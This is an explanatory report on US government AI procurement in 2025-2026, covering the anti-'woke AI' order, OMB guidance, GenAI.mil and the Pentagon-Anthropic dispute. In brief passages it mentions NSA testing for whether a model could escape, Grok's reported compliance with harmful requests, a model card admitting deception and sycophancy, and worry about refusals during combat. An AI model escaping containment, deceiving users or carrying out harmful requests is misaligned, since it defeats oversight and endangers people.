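Trump had signed the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) on July 23, two weeks before the first OneGov AI deal. The order gives three examples of the model behavior it objects to. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would make them for other races. A third had asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI but was obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

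Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer also must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

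The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to satisfy the government's definitions of truth and neutrality to win contracts. The order's text supports part of this concern, since it calls for neutrality but singles out one side's ideas as its example of dogma. However, it also directs OMB to leave vendors room for different approaches, and a company can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its model's instructions and test results.

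OMB's guidance was due in late November and appeared on December 11, by which time all five OneGov offers were open. In this memorandum, M-26-04, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the two principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model, whatever they planned to use it for. This is broader than M-25-21, whose safeguards depend on the use. At a minimum, agencies must request the following from the vendor:

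- the developer's usage policy;
- a "card" describing the model, the system or its data, which often includes known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask how the developer trained the model for accuracy, what standing instructions the model follows, which outputs its filters block and whether the developer changed it to comply with foreign regulations. The agency can also ask for bias tests. A common type compares a model's answers to two matching prompts, such as requests to argue for a policy of each party. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract and, under Trump's order, charge the vendor for removing the model, which could cost far more than the price of a one-dollar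 contract.

These conditions address some of the failures office workers encounter. A chatbot that invents a court case violates the truth-seeking principle, though it could pass a FedRAMP review. But Vought did not set a maximum error rate or require anyone other than the vendor to test for errors. An agency can accept just a card and a usage policy.

The principles also don't cover some dangerous behavior. A model that gave accurate, politically neutral instructions for making a weapon would satisfy both of them. So might a model with the "unsafe compliance" that GSA's team reportedly found in Grok. The 2024 purchasing rules required vendors of general-purpose chatbots to document their red-teaming results. Under M-26-04, agencies can choose whether to ask vendors about red-teaming, and the request covers only bias. A developer's card may still cover other risks, but Vought did not specify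 what it must contain.

Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy had joined the campaign against Grok, objected that vendors would in effect grade themselves. xAI first released Grok 4 without a card. The card it later published acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but, in Hickok's view, gave no meaningful detail about how xAI was reducing them. The updated card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias", and the minimum requirement accomplishes little if a card like that satisfies it.

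Hickok also called the treatment of existing contracts "a massive loophole", because agencies need to add the new terms only "to the extent practicable" and, at the latest, before extending those contracts. This slightly overstates the gap, since Vought's requirement covers each new order. An agency that first ordered Grok in January 2026 would have needed the terms even though GSA had negotiated the deal in September, while agencies that ordered in the autumn could wait to add them. Models under a free open-source license, which presumably include Llama, are exempt, though agencies should check them before use.

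National security systems are exempt too, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What the near-zero prices did

Gruenbaum told FedScoop that GSA preferred "a short initial term" while agencies learned about the tools and the technology changed. A short term is a sensible way to buy something whose value is still unknown. An agency could let thousands of employees try a chatbot on real work, find out which tasks it helped with, and drop it after a year without wasting millions of dollars. Because several companies made similar offers, it could also compare their products.

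The low prices also gave officials a reason to move faster through security reviews, a former GSA employee and another person familiar with the matter told FedScoop, because each month of waiting used up part of the discounted year. That pressure may have helped where reviews were needlessly slow, but it did not encourage the slower work of testing a model on an agency's own tasks. A very low price may even have discouraged testing, because a manager spending a dollar probably doesn't have to explain what the product is for, as one defending a $5 million purchase would.

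GSA was aware of the risk of dependence. MeriTalk reported that GSA officials said in September they were trying to extend the short-term deals so that agencies did not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure" (OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means the company that makes the software). The longer terms for Gemini and Grok let agencies wait longer before paying full price, but they also gave employees more time to build habits, agents and data connections around one company's product. The free engineering help could make that product harder to replace.

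An agency that can switch between ChatGPT and Gemini has some bargaining power, but it has less if its staff have built hundreds of agents that work only with Gemini. The deals did not fix prices for later years. OpenAI expected government customers to get better prices than commercial ones, and Anthropic promised to balance "accessibility with affordability", but neither gave a figure. Agencies using ChatGPT would have to sign a paid agreement or lose access when the one-dollar offer ended in August 2026.

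## GenAI.mil: chatbots for three million defense personnel

While civilian agencies were ordering chatbots separately, the Defense Department gave its whole workforce access through a single website, GenAI.mil. The site opened for unclassified work on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first product. All military personnel, civilian employees and contractors could use it, more than three million people. They needed a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a connection to its unclassified network (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*).

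The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had replaced Task Force Lima a year earlier, led the launch. Every tool on the site is approved for IL5, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff can therefore enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. Sources told DefenseScoop that the rules also prohibited uploading personal data (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of offering GenAI.mil at all classification levels.

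Google's cloud already had approval at FedRAMP High and IL5, so Gemini was ready on the first day. Google Cloud (2025) said the department's data would never train its public models. The company expected staff to use Gemini to summarize policy handbooks, draw up compliance checklists and write risk assessments for operational planning. A mistake in a risk assessment could get someone hurt, so the assessments need much closer checking than the summaries.

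### Hegseth's instruction

Many employees first heard of GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether they had been hacked. Employees soon learned that the site was real from posters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointing like Uncle Sam.

Hegseth also sent all staff a memorandum on launch day that emphasized starting immediately (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). He wrote, "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it," and told them to make AI part of their work "every single day".

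Several employees found this too vague because Hegseth did not explain which tasks suited the tool. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that he did not feel forced to use it, and would not until someone specified the workflows. The military services then turned the instruction into policy. By February 2, 2026, all except the Coast Guard had adopted GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it the "mandated platform" for its users. The Air Force was retiring its earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army kept its older tools available. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing a separate assistant, though its staff could reportedly use GenAI.mil too.

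Some managers added their own rules. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it, so that they would learn a new skill. Such a rule also encourages people to use the chatbot where it does not help.

### What the chatbots could and could not do

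The first version of GenAI.mil was a fairly basic chatbot. Rugge and Schaeffer, two Marine Corps education specialists, tried it in its first weeks and described it in *A first look at GenAI.mil*. It could read PDFs, spreadsheets and images, turn a document into a slide presentation, and chart performance data by rank. But it did not keep files between queries, so an analyst had to upload the same reports for each query. It could not generate images. It also had no application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model, so nobody could link it to planning or logistics systems.

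| Date | New or available | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini chat, file uploads, web search, longer research reports | Stored files, image generation, API |
| March 2026 | Agent Designer, for building custom assistants | API |
| May 2026 | Saved chat histories | API |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both with projects that keep work together | API, access to email |

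Agent Designer was the largest addition. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) introduced it on March 10 as a way for staff to build AI agents for unclassified work without writing code. An agent could use several data sources, carry out multi-step tasks and be shared with a whole team, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The department's examples included writing after-action reports and analyzing financial data. Sharing an agent saves colleagues from building their own, but it also spreads any mistake in its instructions to everyone who uses it.

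By late May, the site also offered persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine (2026). In June, the Department of War announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, its AI-supported search tool, to GenAI.mil so that more employees would find it.

ChatGPT Mil added custom GPTs for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. Grok for Government let users choose faster or more thorough reasoning and store an office's knowledge in reusable "playbooks", according to the Department of War. Grok's maker called itself Starshield AI after Elon Musk merged xAI with SpaceX.

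Users disagreed about GenAI.mil. One defense official said people were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT. A senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the department had provided. In September 2026 another official complained to Vincent that there was no API and no chatbot inside the email inbox. Using Claude on a home computer, this official could finish in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems.

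Six months after Agent Designer launched, the same official said "I can't build agents". Perhaps the official did not know about it, or meant agents that can act in other systems, such as one that reads incoming email and files a request. Staff could not build that kind without an API or access to the inbox. These restrictions are inconvenient, but they limit the damage a faulty agent can do, because a person has to transfer its output to the next system.

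### How many people use it

Published figures for GenAI.mil mix counts of registered users, who have accounts; unique users, who have used the site at least once; and daily users, who use it on a given day. Most of the department's figures are totals of unique users, which can only rise. In June, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a different impression when he spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By July 2 the total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

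| Date in 2026 | Users | How the source describes them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | Unique users | DefenseScoop |
| Late May | 1.3 million | Users | CDO Magazine |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the site | Department of War |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| August 31 | Over 1.7 million | Unique users "onboarded" | Department of War |

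Some news reports, including *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), repeated Michael's remark as a count of daily users. The department's other numbers make this very unlikely. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent about 57 million prompts, an average of 44 each over five and a half months, or about two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in 38 days. Michael's number also fits the series of unique-user counts, so it was probably a count of unique users.

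Constantin also said GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch. Michael said only that there were 80,000 "AI users" in December. He gave that number before describing how the department launched Gemini, so he probably meant people using the department's older tools.

Adoption was fast at first. About a third of the workforce tried the site within eight weeks, and more than half had tried it by the end of August. These figures do not measure how many people returned after their first visit.

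The count of agents is less certain. In June, DefenseScoop reported that the department had created more than 100,000 in recent months, while the Department of War claimed "hundreds of thousands" in the first six months. CDO Magazine's figures for late May include 870,000 agent sessions. Even with the lower count, that is an average of fewer than nine sessions per agent, which suggests that people built many agents, tried them a few times and abandoned them.

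### Why ChatGPT and Grok took months

Officials announced the second and third products, Grok and ChatGPT, months before anyone could use them. The department signed an agreement for Grok on December 22, 2025, and aimed to deploy it in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. The department also promised staff "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network X. In January, Hegseth said Grok would go live "later this month", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Officials announced ChatGPT on February 9. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* described Grok as already on the site, but both products opened on August 31. The department's August announcement of Grok did not mention the feed from X.

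Claude was on the original list too, but the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use kept it off the site.

OpenAI began work in February on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, and one of its officials expected to deploy it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. A former defense official who had taken part in such work called the process "arduous". DISA first builds an environment separate from the commercial product, which involves finding computing power, tracking users and their different security conditions, assembling the data the model will use and anticipating what people will ask it. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

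The search for escape routes goes beyond an ordinary check for leaks because it treats the model itself as a possible threat. But the former official did not mention any test of how often the model gets facts wrong. GSA's testers had reportedly found that Grok tended to carry out harmful requests without added protections. When the Department of War announced Grok's IL5 accreditation, it did not describe any test for this tendency or protections against it.

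OpenAI's models had been available at IL5 inside Microsoft's cloud since 2024, so the models were probably not the main obstacle. The new elements were OpenAI's own product, with its stored files and projects, and an environment that had to serve three million people. These may explain the months of work, though Nextgov's sources did not explain why the July date was missed. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that SpaceX and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions about Grok.

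The delay is striking because Hegseth had promised to remove such steps. In the January speech, he described obstacles in authorization, testing and contracting as "operational risks" and announced a team with the power to waive requirements that Congress had not written into law. It is not publicly known whether the team tried to shorten the reviews of Grok and ChatGPT, but if it did, much of the security work still went ahead.

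Because preparation took so long, ChatGPT Mil launched with an older model, GPT-5.4 Terra. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon.

### Which uses the department allows

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needed a connection and large amounts of computing power. It suggested military uses such as disaster response, reconciling supply records and drafting requests for transport.

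These are statements of intention, and the published conditions are looser. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described safeguards in the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". OpenAI later agreed to limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions in a separate agreement with the department. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* pointed out that the August announcement did not make clear whether those limits also cover ChatGPT Mil. When NOTUS asked a Pentagon official about military planning, intelligence analysis and targeting, the official replied that the tools had IL5 certification but did not address those uses.

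The ban on classified information rules out much combat work, since real target lists and war plans are usually classified. It does not rule out all dangerous work, because documents such as the safety worksheet for a rifle range or the weather analysis for a drone flight can be unclassified. Soldiers asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the chatbot for those two documents, and who would be to blame if it made a mistake that killed someone.

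### Accuracy, training and overreliance

The department claimed at launch that Gemini's connection to Google Search makes its answers reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up). This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, uses software to search a collection of documents and give the model relevant passages before it answers. It often helps, but the quality of the documents limits the quality of the answer.

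A defense official told DefenseScoop that the default setting was "catastrophic for accuracy" because it drew on stored copies of web pages. The department's older tools searched collections that users had assembled for their own purposes. Staff could turn off the web content, but the official doubted that an inexperienced user would know to look for that option. Google sent DefenseScoop a document on how it selects material but did not answer specific questions.

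The department and the official may each be right about different tasks. Web search probably helps with questions about a company's products, but it could easily mislead someone who needs the current wording of an Army regulation. Testing Gemini on a few hundred military questions, with and without web content, would show how much difference that content makes, but neither side cited such a test.

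Individual users have reported mixed results. An infantry corporal used Gemini to write standard operating procedures for his company and found it covered points he had missed, but warned that people had to check its work. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans that lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some generic "AI slop".

Michael's best example of the benefits was a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time but that AI could help draft in five. The savings could be large, because Congress required about 1,400 defense reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). But Michael did not say who had checked the finished report or how long that took. Lawmakers use these reports to oversee the department and may have no other source for the facts in them.

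None of the department's announcements of the three products gives an error rate on military tasks or cites a study of overreliance, which means accepting a model's answers without checking them. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War, described the site's "proven reliability", but the evidence was that the site had never gone down. Michael mentioned that the department used case studies of how people use GenAI.mil to spread popular uses. Such studies can identify useful tasks without measuring mistakes.

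In the meantime the department relies on its users, who see a green banner about what they may share and a notice to double-check the tool's answers. Training is free, and Lopez gave the address of an online course the day after launch. But more than a week later, DefenseScoop's sources said the department had not released comprehensive guides or formal training. The announcements did not make training a condition of logging in. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop. That is about 3 percent of the users at the time, although Michael's figure may cover only live classes. In September the department offered live and recorded training for each of the three products, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

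Michael acknowledged "risk in everything" but compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, which people can also misuse. The comparison works for deliberate misuse but less well for honest mistakes, because a chatbot writes finished paragraphs that employees can paste into reports under their own names.

### The warning about "shadow AI"

In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without authorization. These tools could leak data and create other security risks, according to NOTUS. Congress separately ordered the department to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software.

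The warning supports the case for GenAI.mil, since people who have an approved chatbot have less reason to paste work into a public one. Some of the soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop in December had previously used commercial models for administrative tasks. However, people will switch to an approved tool only if it is good enough. An official who finds a personal Claude subscription twelve times as fast will be tempted to use it for work, even if this official never did.

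### AI that helps decide what is secret

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI to help classify information. The department will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools from the Air Force, and has six months to begin a small deployment. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Until now, only specially designated officials have made these decisions, which are the first judgments that a piece of information needs protection.

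Feinberg's reason was that existing procedures lead to wrong classifications, keep useful data inaccessible and delay the public release of information. An Air Force notice in August described frequent overclassification, a backlog of about 140 million paper pages and hundreds of officials working with outdated programs.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that overclassification is a problem and thought automation could help. But Wallin worried that an AI system could also make mistakes faster than people do, and that nobody would notice before the information had been shared. Allies with weaker cybersecurity might also receive information sooner. An adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless-looking documents, which is hard to prevent by judging each document separately.

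If ACME marked a secret document as unclassified, an employee could upload it in good faith to GenAI.mil, where the IL5 safeguards would be too weak for it. The department did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use.

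## January to March 2026: the dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In January 2026 the Defense Department decided that AI companies should no longer place their own limits on lawful military work. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, and its talks with the department collapsed on February 27. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the same day.

### Hegseth's AI strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on January 9. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

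Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general. That is probably right about the contracts, but the strategy did not cancel the department's internal rules on autonomous weapons or its ethical principles for AI. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so it was unclear how much of that guidance would remain in effect.

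He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A supplier that held back its military version for extra testing could lose business to a faster one. The target was optimistic, since ChatGPT had taken months to reach GenAI.mil.

To speed things up, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the same waiver powers as the team he had announced in his January speech. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate as well as test and evaluation, so the board could in principle waive parts of both the security review and the behavioral testing.

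Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he used it in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among offices. If he meant models, he accepted the risk of misbehavior for the whole department, without separating office chatbots from military agents. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

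One safety argument for moving quickly is that a year-old model usually makes more mistakes than its successor. But the measures Hegseth ordered cover speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on missions, not error rates. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, though his concern there was ideological "tuning".

### The negotiation with Anthropic

Michael had been examining the department's AI contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, and thought Anthropic's terms were too restrictive. In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he said the talks took three months, with Anthropic offering exceptions one at a time as he described scenarios such as a Chinese hypersonic missile attack or a drone swarm. He decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. In Pirate Wires,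 he added that he could not know every exception a department of three million people would need.

He also worried that the software might fail during a fight, and Fortune (2026) quoted him recalling the thought that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left troops at risk. He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier. News reports described Claude as the only model on the department's classified networks. OpenAI's models were a possible alternative because they had been approved for Secret data in Microsoft's cloud since early 2025. But Palantir had already built Claude into software for defense agencies, and the security approval did not provide the same integration for OpenAI's models.

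The dispute was public by mid-February. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

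By then Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions considerably. In 2024, even with its exceptions for government customers, it still prohibited any use of Claude to design or use weapons. Now it said it supported all lawful national security uses except those two. It is unclear when Anthropic dropped the wider restrictions.

On February 24 Hegseth formally demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions on Claude Gov, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). The deadline was 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic refused, the department could end its contract, designate the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

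The day before the deadline, Michael described the department's final offer in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. The department would acknowledge in writing both the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its existing policies on autonomous weapons. It also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new wording "made virtually no progress" and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

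Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the demand that day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called two of the threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Michael would probably have answered that the danger was relying on an essential supplier that could refuse. His public reply was more personal, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

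On February 27, Hegseth announced on X that he was having the department designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose, and he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Peacock's *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026) reproduces the post. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, and it promised to go to court. It received the formal letter on March 4, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

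### Who should set the limits?

The department's argument starts with accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and military force, and courts can enforce them, but voters have no control over the people who write Anthropic's usage policy. Michael told CBS News that one private company should not control the rules of the US military. In Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026), he said that a company selling AI to the Department of War had to let the department do "Department of War things".

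People who don't trust Hegseth can also share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a longtime critic of military AI, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations could make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

A supplier's limits can also cause practical problems, because officers have to know beforehand what their equipment will do. If permission depends on how a company interprets "fully autonomous", they may have to call the company during a crisis, or find out only when the model refuses. Anthropic's willingness to grant exceptions helps only if someone foresees the need and asks in time.

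The department's position is weaker on the two uses. Michael said that the law and Pentagon policy already prohibited them, in which case a contract clause would have added little restriction. When asked why the department would not agree to one, he said the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would never tell a company in writing that it could not defend itself. In other words, the department wanted to remain free to change its policy, which is a coherent aim but also what Anthropic feared.

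Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On surveillance, he argued that the law permits too much. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but AI can now automatically combine the records of millions of people, which would once have taken an impossible number of analysts. A promise to obey the law does not prevent such surveillance, because much of it is legal.

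Amodei's argument about weapons was narrower. He considered partially autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. But he said current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and could not exercise the judgment that trained troops do. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

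Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, largely agreed, though people might have expected him to side with the Pentagon because he had been at the center of its 2018 dispute with Google over Project Maven. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", particularly for fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, called the two limits "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

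Anthropic's argument about reliability is easier to defend than its argument about surveillance, because a manufacturer can refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe without claiming any say over government policy. On surveillance, the company sought a restriction that Congress had not enacted. Amodei's justification, quoted by Pirate Wires, was that AI developers "see this technology on the front line". That experience gives them useful knowledge but no democratic mandate. Still, Anthropic could not stop the government from using other tools for such surveillance, and Amodei acknowledged that the department was free to choose another supplier. The accountability argument is a better justification for switching suppliers than for punishing Anthropic.

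### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Michael's claim that Pentagon policy already ruled out weapons without human involvement reflects a common misunderstanding of the directive.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Does it need special approval from senior officials? |
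|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets. The weapon may then track them, rank them and choose when to fire. | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as shooting down missiles fired at a ship |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further action by an operator | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

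Designers of all these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That phrase has not changed since 2012, according to an annotated copy of the directive from the think tank CNAS (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

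Even senior officers misunderstand the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defenses against drones said it required a human to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the colonel "simply wrong".

The special approval requires three senior officials to agree before a weapon enters formal development, and three to agree again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Before fielding, they also need a legal review and test results from realistic conditions. Officials required far less for any of the department's chatbots. However, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent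 military need", and tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

The directive also leaves some difficult cases open. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a commander sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. Under the directive, a weapon does not count as semi-autonomous if its operator selects only a general class of target, such as every tank of one model. But the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may pursue the individual tanks from the original formation.

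The directive's most important gap for language models is that it excludes non-weapon systems and all cyber capabilities. Software that ranks targets for an officer may therefore fall outside it, even if the officer approves each suggestion within seconds. Just Security notes that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out military tasks would fit.

Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, so Michael may have been right about current practice. But the directive is department policy, so officials can change it without Congress. In June 2026 Trump ordered them to update it within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

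### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, includes parts of the agreement the company had reached the day before. The company said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. It also opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI named three "red lines" for the department's use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract language OpenAI published is narrower than these company principles.

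| Subject | Published term | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | No |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No |
| High-stakes decisions | The AI will not make those that need a human's approval under the same rules | No |
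| Private information in intelligence work | The department will follow the Fourth Amendment, surveillance laws and its own directives | No |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit | No |
| Surveillance of Americans (added March 2) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Yes, for purchased data |
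| Defense intelligence agencies, such as the NSA (added March 2) | No use without a new agreement | Yes |
| Deployment | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff | Yes |

The contract's ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and permits autonomous weapons after a review, so the ban may cover very little. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, which already applied.

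OpenAI argued that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. The contract gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, which supports this argument for the testing requirement. But the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the department could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. The full contract, which is not public, might settle the question.

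These terms resemble the offer Michael described to CBS News, in which the department would acknowledge existing surveillance laws and weapons policies. OpenAI seems to have accepted much the same approach that Anthropic rejected. Nobody outside the talks can compare the wording, because Anthropic's drafts are also unpublished.

OpenAI's original agreement prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which left room for any lawful monitoring. On March 2, OpenAI announced two new sentences. One prohibits intentional use of the AI for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Under the other, the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal data bought from commercial sellers.

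Buying such data was Amodei's main example of surveillance that is legal but shouldn't be. OpenAI's contract now restricted this more than existing law did. The Intercept later concluded that the deal still allowed any use the government considers legal. That conclusion fairly describes the weapons clause but overstates what the contract allows with purchased data.

Critics have a better objection to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US surveillance practice distinguishes between targeting people and collecting their communications incidentally. An agency that lawfully monitors a foreigner abroad will also collect that person's messages to Americans. Critics read the wording as letting an analyst have the AI search and summarize those messages, since the government had not set out to monitor Americans. Similarly, location data bought to find one foreign suspect could include thousands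 of Americans who were nearby.

A more generous reading is that "intentionally" only protects the department from breaching the contract by accident, for example when an analyst doesn't know that an account belongs to an American. The published text fits both readings, but the first new sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department could cite in favor of the narrower reading.

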